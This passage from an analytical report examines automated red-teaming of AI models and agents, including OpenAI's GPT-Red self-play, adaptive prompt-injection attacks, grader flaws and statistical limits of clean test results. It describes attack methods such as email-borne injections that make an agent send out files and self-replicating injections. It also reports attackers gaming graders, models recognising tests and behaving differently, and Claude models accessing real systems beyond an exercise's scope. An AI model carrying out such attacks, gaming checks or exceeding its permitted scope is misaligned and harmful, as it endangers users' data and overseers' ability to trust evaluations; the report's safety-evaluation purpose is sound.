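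Both developers and users can neglect software. A small project may have no one with time to review a report of a flaw, or a hospital may run an old version of a program whose developers fixed the flaw months ago. AI can make it easier to write a fix for the small project, but someone with authority over the code still has to accept and release it. The hospital needs someone to install the update and check that its equipment still works. Until that happens, each new fix the developers publish gives attackers another flaw to try there.

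## 2022–2026: automated red-team loops for AI models and agents

When an AI model runs on its developer's servers, everyone gets the repaired version as soon as the developer switches to it. This avoids one of the delays that leave software users exposed, the wait for them to install a patch. It is less certain that an automated attacker finds the failures that matter, or that retraining removes them.

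Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies instructions that conflict with what the developer or user wants. A direct injection arrives in the chat, while an indirect one is in something an agent reads as it works, such as an email or a web page. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw from mid-2025 that let specially written emails make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

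### One model tests another

In 2022, Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A third model, trained to recognize offensive text, graded the replies. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* reports that the method found tens of thousands of offensive replies. The experiment automated the search for failures but not their repair.

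*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) added a repair step to automated red-teaming. An attacking model wrote prompts, the target answered, and other models graded the answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the attacker on the prompts that had worked and the target on its own best-graded answers, and repeated the process. After four rounds, the target broke safety rules up to 84.7% less often and remained about as helpful on ordinary prompts.

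By December 2025, OpenAI was using such a loop on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. CyberScoop reports that the company trained an attacker to look for prompt injections that lead the agent through long harmful tasks, and let it try each one in a simulator first. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the attacker found a new class of injections and that OpenAI shipped a retrained model in response. Both that article and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, report the company's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

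### How GPT-Red is trained

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a much larger version of the loop. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model it keeps for internal use, to attack other models. The company started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with reinforcement learning, using about as much compute as that stage took for a recent production model.

Suppose an agent has to summarize an email. GPT-Red can rewrite the body of the email and tries to make the agent send a private file to an outside address. It drafts an attack, tests it on the agent and revises it based on the result, but only the attack it finally submits counts. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider could not reach, and a rejected attack gets no reward. The training program puts an accepted attack into the email and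 lets the agent continue. GPT-Red wins if the agent sends the file. The agent is supposed to ignore the hidden instruction and finish the summary.

An agent that refused to open any email would resist the attack but fail its own task. Counting that failure avoids a weakness of DARPA's 2016 scoring, which rewarded doing nothing.

Reinforcement learning then trains GPT-Red and the agents against each other, a method called self-play. The agents get better at resisting the attacks that worked, so GPT-Red has to find new ones.

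GPT-Red trained against many models because attackers trained against a single model were too specialized. In early experiments with one target, the attacker often settled on one type of attack. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed target, it did well against that target and worse against others. An early version trained against nine targets at once learned to look for each one's weakness, and many of its attacks on one model failed on the other eight.

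According to OpenAI's own summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red finished its training before it wrote attacks used to train GPT-5.6, the released model, so the defender was trained last. GPT-Red could still revise its attacks during some of the later tests, but the published results don't include a version of GPT-Red retrained to beat GPT-5.6.

### What GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI kept some attacks and tasks out of GPT-5.6's training so that it could test the model on them.

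| Test | What training had left out | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The test environments | 0.05% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks | The more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one set of tasks from each area, and all coding tasks for agents | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |
| GPT-Red making new attacks in scenarios from a public contest | The scenarios and goals | Under 4% of attempts |
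| Attacks that people wrote for that contest | All of them | None, after a person corrected one grading error |

The 0.05%, the most impressive figure, covers only direct injections. The second row matters more for an agent that reads other people's emails and web pages. GPT-5.6 did much worse on that test, which resembles testing a software patch with new proofs of vulnerability instead of the one that prompted it. The test was deliberately hard, though, and Wallace and colleagues warn that grading mistakes can keep even a perfect model from a perfect score. The contest scenarios also left out the safeguards that surround the model in real products.

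The gains over older models are large. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, a class of direct injections, while GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2%. But several things changed between those models, and Wallace and colleagues report no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red. Their experiment on a smaller model is better evidence that the loop itself helps. They trained it against an unchanging attacker, against an unchanging attacker that could test its attacks first, and by self-play. The model improved fastest and became most resistant with self-play.

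### Attackers that adapt to the defense

Tests with a fixed list of attacks can make a weak defense look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reexamined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original tests had shown attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

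Three of the 12 defenses relied on retraining. One of these had let through only 2% of the attacks in a standard test set, but an automated search aimed at it succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition researchers had already seen training on a fixed set of attacks fail quickly. Only training that kept producing new attacks gave meaningful protection, and only against the kind of attack used in training. GPT-Red, which Nasr also worked on, takes this second approach.

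Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. This doesn't mean that a typical participant was better than the search. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of defeating a defense, the chance that at least one would succeed is more than 99%. But a popular product also faces many attackers, so the combined figure is more relevant to its developer.

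Another public contest shows the same gap between single attempts and combined effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Just over 60,000 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. When the researchers turned the contest's attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

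OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the contest scenarios, compared with 13% for humans, but the two figures probably don't measure the same kind of effort. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had a model write a new one, so the 13% seems to describe individual human attacks. GPT-Red could try many versions and see how the target reacted. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it first, which suggests that much of GPT-Red's lead comes from testing attacks on the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

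### Tests of working agents in 2026

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals against the live system. It cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, made the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order. One machine is not a representative sample, but the result shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system.

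In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They had an AI system propose explanations for why an agent might fail, test them and keep those that held up repeatedly. They then used these explanations to write only one attack for each new case.

| Test set | Type of attack | Success against Claude Code | Success against Codex |
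|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | Harmful requests spread over several messages | 77% | 75% |
| AgentDyn | Instructions hidden in content | 25% | 20% |
| DTap | Both | 48% | 37% |

The overall average was 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier method tested. Both agents ran on open-weight models instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's own, so these rates do not describe the products as most people use them. The experiment tests the programs around the model as much as the model itself.

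Mao and colleagues also wrote patches for the weaknesses they had found. The patches operated outside the model, for example by checking for authorization before an agent took a privileged action. On AgentHazard, the patches together lowered the attacks' average success rate from 76% to 35%, which was better than any of the three general-purpose defenses tested. However, they replayed the old attacks without adapting them to the patches, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often.

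### A grader instead of a crash detector

Harm from an AI model usually produces no signal as clear as a crash, so something has to judge each result. Developers can make this judgment easier by choosing the attacker's goal in advance. If the goal is to extract a secret PIN, ordinary code can check whether the PIN appears in the answer. DARPA did something similar in 2016 when it set machines the goal of reading four bytes of secret data.

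Jailbreaks are harder to grade. OpenAI scores them with a rubric based on how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red could have scored well by supplying harmful text itself and asking only for a translation of it, so Wallace and colleagues added a filter that rejects such attacks.

Even a check written in ordinary code can be wrong. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target was told never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker was rewarded although nothing harmful had happened. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities.

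A small error rate in the grader can hide a large improvement. Suppose a model fails in 100 of 10,000 test runs, and the grader catches 80% of real failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. It will flag 80 real failures and 99 false ones, or 179 in total. If retraining cuts the real failures to ten, the grader will flag eight of them and about 100 harmless runs. The reported total will fall by only about 40%, to 108, even though real failures fell by 90%.

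Missed failures are more dangerous in these loops than in crash detection because the loop trains the target on the grader's verdicts. If the grader misses a harmful action, the target gets the same reward as for behaving well. Training can then make the harmful behavior more common while the measured failure rate falls. A crash detector can also miss a flaw, but that doesn't cause the program to develop more flaws of the same kind.

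Human review is the obvious remedy for errors by model graders, but it limits how much a loop can do. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, and warn that models used as graders can be fooled like any other model. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 20,812 usable responses in an automated experiment. That was too many to read, so they relied on a single model as judge. Human review was also a bottleneck for open-source maintainers in 2026.

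### Retraining instead of a patch

Developers who retrain a model to remove a weakness have to test the new model's behavior and infer from the results whether the weakness is gone, because there is no changed line of code they could read to confirm it.

Retraining may also change behavior unrelated to the attack. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for such changes and found that the model kept its normal abilities and did not resist attacks by refusing legitimate requests. Such tests can miss problems, just as wrong patches often pass a software project's functional tests. But a maintainer can usually remove a harmful patch without undoing others. A developer who finds that retraining had an unwanted effect has to train again, add a safeguard outside the model or return to an older version with its old weaknesses.

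Retraining has one advantage over patching, because a model can apply what it learned from some attacks to others. A patch that checks the length of a reading list does nothing for flaws elsewhere in the program. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in OpenAI's adversarial coding tasks, even though it saw none of those tasks in training.

Filters and permission checks are closer to ordinary patches because they sit outside the model and people can often inspect their rules, but they aren't sufficient. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters based on trained models, and adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

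### What attacker and target may both miss

GPT-Red was developed from GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 comes from the same company and model family. If neither model recognizes some kind of harmful instruction, GPT-Red may never try it and GPT-5.6 may never learn to resist it. The machines in DARPA's 2016 final had a similar problem because they all relied on the same fuzzer.

Some direct evidence suggests that different models share weaknesses. Mao and colleagues used explanations found on one model to attack another, and these attacks succeeded 88% as often as attacks using explanations found on the second model itself. Shared weaknesses help a red team because what it learns about one model is useful against the next. They also mean that adding models to the loop may bring in fewer new ideas than it would if the models had different weaknesses.

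The attacks from the human contest are the best check on this risk in OpenAI's results, because people wrote them without GPT-Red's help. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attackers have defeated many defenses that did well against fixed sets. A stronger test would let a large group of people attack GPT-5.6 directly and adapt to its responses.

Some gaps come from the training setup. GPT-Red can alter only one tool response or a limited set of files, so it is not trained on attacks that depend on several sources at once. Wallace and colleagues also say that it has had less training with images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

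An attacking model may also find little harm because it was given the wrong instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, then gave one attacking model 45 different sets of instructions. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. All the instructions came from only five originals, so other differences between the originals may explain part of these differences in success. The effect of the type of harm named in the instructions is clearer, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Changing it typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as the 1.31 for changing the target model.

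### An environment that keeps changing

Maintainers who test a version of a program know that its code will stay the same until someone changes it. An agent's behavior depends on its model, but also on its tools, the program that runs it and whatever it reads that day. Mao and colleagues found that the attacks published with the DTap test set succeeded against the model MiniMax-M2.7 53% of the time when it ran in Claude Code and 16% of the time in Codex. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the reverse pattern, with 37% in Claude Code and 58% in Codex. Each comparison used the same model and attacks, but a developer could not have predicted the result in one program from a test in the other.

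Knowledge of weaknesses doesn't always carry over to new kinds of tasks, so a red team may have to search again. Attacks based on explanations that Mao and colleagues found on DTap succeeded 53.7% of the time on AgentHazard but only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn.

Longer tasks can reveal failures that occur without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It then built new tests from the incidents, so the loop included these failures only after people had seen them in use.

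### The case for automation

Supporters of automated red-teaming point to its scale. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that work on many different requests. It also planned to keep searching after release. Training needs large numbers of attacks, and people could not produce nearly as many. Scale is probably the strongest argument for the method, since Nasr and colleagues' results show that a small, fixed set of attacks provides little protection.

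In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent that sets up and runs attacks from a plain description of the goal, which they say cuts weeks of work to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the tool. About 85% of the agent's attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model succeeded, but a high success rate against one model doesn't show how many different weaknesses the agent found. Automation saves time only if the grader's results need little human checking.

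The diversity of attacks is harder to establish than their speed. *AutoPI* (2026) warns that an attacker can achieve a high success rate by repeating one trick, which teaches the target to recognize only that trick. Most automated attackers are rewarded for each success, which does little to encourage variety. GPT-Red was trained against many models to correct this, and many attacks failed to transfer between targets, which suggests that the training helped. However, Wallace and colleagues judge variety within a single task from their own reading of the attacks and report no count of distinct types.

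Automated attackers can find new types of failure. In June 2026, GPT-Red discovered prompt injections that make an agent copy the injection into its own emails or files, where another agent might read it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw this only in simulation, and that OpenAI's examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of infected agents. OpenAI has since made self-copying a goal in GPT-Red's training, so that later models can learn to resist it.

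Supporters can also point to measurable hardening. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model, and developers can repeat the measurement with each release. But the result depends on the attacker. OpenAI had trained its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's summary. Those models became more resistant, but GPT-Red still found working attacks on all of them up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI expects to train stronger attackers, which may find working attacks on GPT-5.6.

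Few other developers can afford to run this loop at the same scale. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) compares GPT-Red's computing needs to those of fine-tuning a leading model, and notes that cheaper attackers often work poorly on models they were not trained against. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private to prevent criminals from using it, but this also prevents smaller companies from testing their agents with it.

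## What a passed red-team loop can certify about an AI agent

Suppose a company runs such a loop on an agent that handles email for office staff, and after many rounds the attacker stops succeeding. The company wants to conclude that the agent is safe enough to sell, but first it has to define "safe enough". It decides this means that over the next year, fewer than one in 100,000 of the agent's tasks will send private information to the wrong person.

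The loop's clean result supports that claim only if several other things are true:

1. The attacker was strong enough to find the failures that real attackers would find.
2. The grader recognized failures when they happened.
3. The tests resembled the agent's real work.
4. The repairs last, and nothing else makes the agent worse during the year.
5. The agent behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

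The clean result can't establish these premises, because a weak attacker, a poor grader and a safe agent all produce it.

### What 3,000 clean tests allow

Even if every premise holds, the number of tests limits what the company can claim. Suppose the agent fails each test independently with probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean tests in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

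(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
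| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 0.1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Supporting the company's claim of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean tests. An automated loop has an advantage here because it can feasibly run that many tests and human testers can't.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 30 attacks in 100 wordings each, and the wording never affects whether the agent resists an attack, the company has effectively run only 30 tests. The bound is then about 10%.

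If the company stops at the first clean round, the agent can also pass by chance. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% and retraining does not reduce it. Each round of 3,000 tests still has a 5% chance of coming out clean, so the chance of at least one clean round in 20 is 64%. The company therefore needs to run a fresh set of tests after the last round and accept the result, whatever it is.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that an attack success rate describes only one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. The paper suggests using a series of runs to get a rough benchmark. Multiple runs help account for the randomness in an agent's answers, but repeating the same prompts gives little information about how the agent would respond to others.

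For the most dangerous failures, testing falls short by a huge margin. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered the standard for critical aircraft systems, which allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. If someone starts with no useful knowledge of a system and watches it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours is about

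*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system with a failure-free record has only an even chance of repeating it. An agent that has completed 3,000 tasks cleanly therefore has about an even chance of completing the next 3,000 cleanly, which a busy office might get through in a few days. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that other evidence, such as the record of similar products or a good development process, could not close the gap for requirements this extreme.

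### Attackers don't choose at random

The 3/*n* bound applies only if future inputs come from the same source as the tests. Suppose one malicious email in a thousand gets past the agent. An attacker who tries 3,000 malicious emails has a 95% chance that at least one works, by the same calculation that gave the bound. The attacker can then send the one that worked to every customer, and the agent's failure rate on those emails could be close to 100%.

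The bound also doesn't cover emails that an adaptive attacker could write but the loop's attacker would never have produced. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the published defenses they tested. When the agent faces an opponent, a clean result shows that a particular attacker, with a particular budget and level of access, found nothing, which can be useful to know but doesn't establish a failure rate.

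Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018), a paper on the statistics of fuzzing, offers a way to estimate how much more a bigger budget would have found. It borrows methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If *f*<sub>1</sub> kinds of behavior have appeared exactly once in *n* tests, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 attacks in the final round each used a trick that no other attack used. The next attack would then have about a 1 in 50 chance of using a new trick, so it would be too early to stop. A low figure is harder to interpret, because an attacker that keeps repeating itself also produces one.

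The estimate is also unreliable for attackers that learn. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) defines residual risk as the chance that a fuzzing campaign that has found no errors so far would find one if it continued. A modern fuzzer builds on its earlier inputs, so its chance of reaching a particular bug rises over time. The paper found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, and that an engineer who trusted them might have stopped orders of magnitude too soon. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning also improve over time, so the same bias probably affects red-team loops.

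New failures also take much more computing power to find. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analyzed more than four years of processor time spent testing almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug within a fixed time could require doubling the machines again. At that rate, ten times as many machines would find only about three more bugs in the same time. A red-team loop can therefore stop finding failures while harder-to-find ones remain.

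Attackers who search the same way as the loop also need increasing effort to find each new failure, which gives the defender some protection. But an attacker with a better model or a different method may easily find failures that were hard for the loop to find, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox flaws that an earlier model had missed.

### When the grader misses failures

If the grader detects only a share *s* of real failures, a clean result bounds only the rate of failures the grader can detect, and the bound on the true rate becomes 3/(*sn*). With *s* = 80%, 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The correction is this small only if the grader still detects at least 80% of failures after the loop has finished.

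The share of an agent's failures that the grader recognizes, *s*, probably doesn't stay constant during training. Suppose the agent starts with 100 failures in 100,000 tasks, and the grader recognizes 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the agent gets a perfect score, but the other 20 failures remain. The grader recognizes none of them, so *s* has fallen from 0.8 to zero, and running more tests with the same grader would never reveal them.

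Reviewers therefore need to check the grader again after the final round by reading sessions that it passed. Even if they read 300 of these sessions and find no failure, up to 1% of all passed sessions could still contain one.

### Whether the tests resemble use

Srivastava and colleagues use a bank's chatbot to show why the choice of tests matters. If the attacks are unrelated to banking, their success rate can be a misleading measure of how secure the chatbot is in its job. Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed how much the setting can matter.

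In August, AISI disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved in a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

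Anthropic had separately searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which it thought a Claude model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found three incidents of unauthorized access to real systems, or about one for every 47,000 records. AISI's rate was about one in five, nearly 10,000 times higher. The comparison is rough because the two counts used different definitions and involved different models, and the models in Anthropic's incidents had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. But no plausible correction for these differences would eliminate the gap.

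At the failure rate AISI reported, 15 runs would have had a 97% chance of showing at least one failure. A developer could learn less about this failure from a million tests in a different setting than from those 15 runs.

The system in use may also lack protections that the tested system had. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. Even a perfect test result for the filtered system would not have applied to those conversations.

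### How long a result stays valid

The company's claim covers a year, but it tested only one version of the agent. If the company retrains the model, gives it a new tool or changes the program that runs it, the old test results apply only to the earlier version. Rerunning every saved attack shows whether the old repairs still work against those attacks. It doesn't restore the 3/*n* bound, because the company has already used them to train the agent.

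Some evidence may carry over from one version to the next. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses experience with earlier models as one reason to think that newer ones have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with their developers' intentions. But it also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Carrying evidence forward is more reasonable after a small update than after a move to a much more capable model.

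A company could reduce the problem by certifying only a fixed version, for a few months, and testing again after every change. Automation makes this practical. But attackers can still improve during those months, since a model that becomes public in that time may let them do things that the loop's attacker could not.

### Agents that can recognize a test

Researchers have found that leading AI models can often tell tests from real use, and sometimes behave differently in the two. An agent that does this can pass honestly graded tests and still fail in real use. Similarly, one machine's decoy in DARPA's 2016 contest behaved differently when rivals' tools analyzed it.

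If an agent always behaves well when it recognizes a test, only the tests it mistakes for real work are evidence of how it will behave in use. If it recognizes 90% of 3,000 tests, 300 informative tests remain, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognizes all of them, there is no bound. Adding tests doesn't help if they share telltale signs, such as invented company names or an inbox with only four emails.

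Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real tasks, and can measure how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. But a model could recognize a test without mentioning it, so the measured rate is only a minimum for how often it recognizes tests. Anthropic accepts that unmentioned recognition may be more common than it believes. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims, warned that test recognition might have weakened the results of the assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

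### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's August report is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to argue that its models are safe enough. It covers, among other things, misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to an organization's systems might tamper with them or with the organization's decisions. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from such tampering as low. According to The Next Web, it had rated the same risk as very low in February.

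Most of the argument's eight main claims depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight methods. The absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that little sabotage is happening if the models lack that ability, but weak evidence if they have it. Similarly, how strongly a clean red-team loop supports an agent's safety depends on whether the agent can evade the loop's tests.

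In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk had been low in July. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

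Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions stayed the same throughout Anthropic's checks.

Limited capability is a legitimate reason to call a system safe, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its aims. But this reason stops applying once models become capable enough. METR relied on it partly in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Since then, METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while doubting the support for them. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from AI automating research was low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate.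 By November, it was less comfortable about the same risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

If METR's conclusion rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, better red-team results would have changed it very little. Such results could matter much more once models are capable enough that such a conclusion has to rest on their behavior.

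### What can supplement the loop

Each of the usual additions to automated testing supports some of the premises and leaves others as they were.

| Addition | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human red team | Ideas that the automated attacker lacks, and a check on the grader | Attacks that nobody on the team thinks of, and any later version of the agent |
| Incident data | Failures under real conditions | Failures that nobody noticed, and harm already done |
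| Limits on permissions | A limit on harm that holds however the model behaves | Harm through permitted actions, and mistakes in setting the limits |
| Proof | Certainty about one property for every covered input | Every other property, and errors in the assumptions |

Human testers are most useful where the attacking and target models may share blind spots, and a large public contest is better than a small hired team. However, the agent may still recognize a public contest as a test.

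Incident data doesn't depend on guesses about what real use looks like, but someone has to find the incidents. Anthropic's search of 141,000 records missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a whole set of tests with internet access. The company found the incident only in August, while preparing records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records, of which an initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Its coverage is reassuring, although a Claude model was again judging the behavior of Claude models.

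Incidents can also show that a known weakness matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' tendency to reason their way to convenient conclusions and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier documents, so its tests had found the problem but had not led to an adequate repair.

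Limiting an agent's permissions helps most with the premises that testing supports least. If a separate program lets the email agent write only to addresses the user has approved, the agent can't send a file to a stranger, however clever the attack is and whether or not the agent treats the situation as a test. The agent could still send the wrong file to an approved colleague, and it becomes less useful because each new address needs approval.

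The limits must actually be in place. In Anthropic's four incidents, the evaluators thought they had cut the models off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment would have exposed the mistake. Checking such a limit is far easier than checking a model's intentions.

### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can show that a fault is absent, which Dijkstra said testing could never do. Until recently, such proofs required too much work for most software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

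OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a project that automatically turned existing fuzzing harnesses from Google's OSS-Fuzz service into formal specifications. The fuzzer had checked that the program handled the inputs it happened to try, but Claude had to prove that the program handled every input of up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs is more than 150 million digits long, so fuzzing could test only a negligible fraction of them.

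The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody needs to read them because a separate program checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an especially suitable task for language models. If a model writes a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to verify. It accepts only valid proofs, which makes it a sound oracle, unlike a crash detector or a grading model.

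According to OpenNET, the work also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that continuous fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. This is direct evidence that many bugs can remain after a loop of automated tests stops finding any.

What the proofs guarantee is still quite narrow:

- **Entry points:** EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 harnesses. Code that those harnesses don't reach has no guarantee.
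- **The property:** The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. It could still return the wrong answer or show one user another's files.
- **The environment:** The proofs are about a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other kinds of processor, for which the compiled code is different.
- **The program:** Each test program runs a single thread, so the proofs don't cover errors that arise when several threads interfere with each other.

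Proofs can go further when a program has a written specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

Mistakes in the assumptions are harder to find than mistakes in the proof, because the proof checker doesn't test them. SP1 Hypercube is a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Two teams formally verified its core components, but the Ethereum Foundation reports that people later found gaps in what the verification covered, beyond the limitations the teams already knew about. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points to one way such gaps can arise. To prove something about a system, people first have to describe it in the language of the proof tool, and they often choose a description that makes the proof easier.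 The proof may then be valid for a system slightly different from the real one.

For the email agent, nobody can yet state the company's main claim precisely enough to prove it, because "private information" and "the wrong person" depend on what the people involved want, whereas "crash" has an exact meaning. But someone could prove that the address-checking program stops every message whose recipient isn't on the approved list, whatever the model writes. The proof could treat the model as an unknown source of text, just as the library proofs treat their inputs, so it would need no assumptions about the model's training or honesty. It would have to assume that every message passes through the checking program and that the agent can't edit the list.

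The company could use proofs and permissions to rule out the worst outcomes, and use the red-team loop to reduce how often the remaining, less serious failures occur. For those failures, a bound of one in 100,000 may be good enough.

### What the new audit rules ask for

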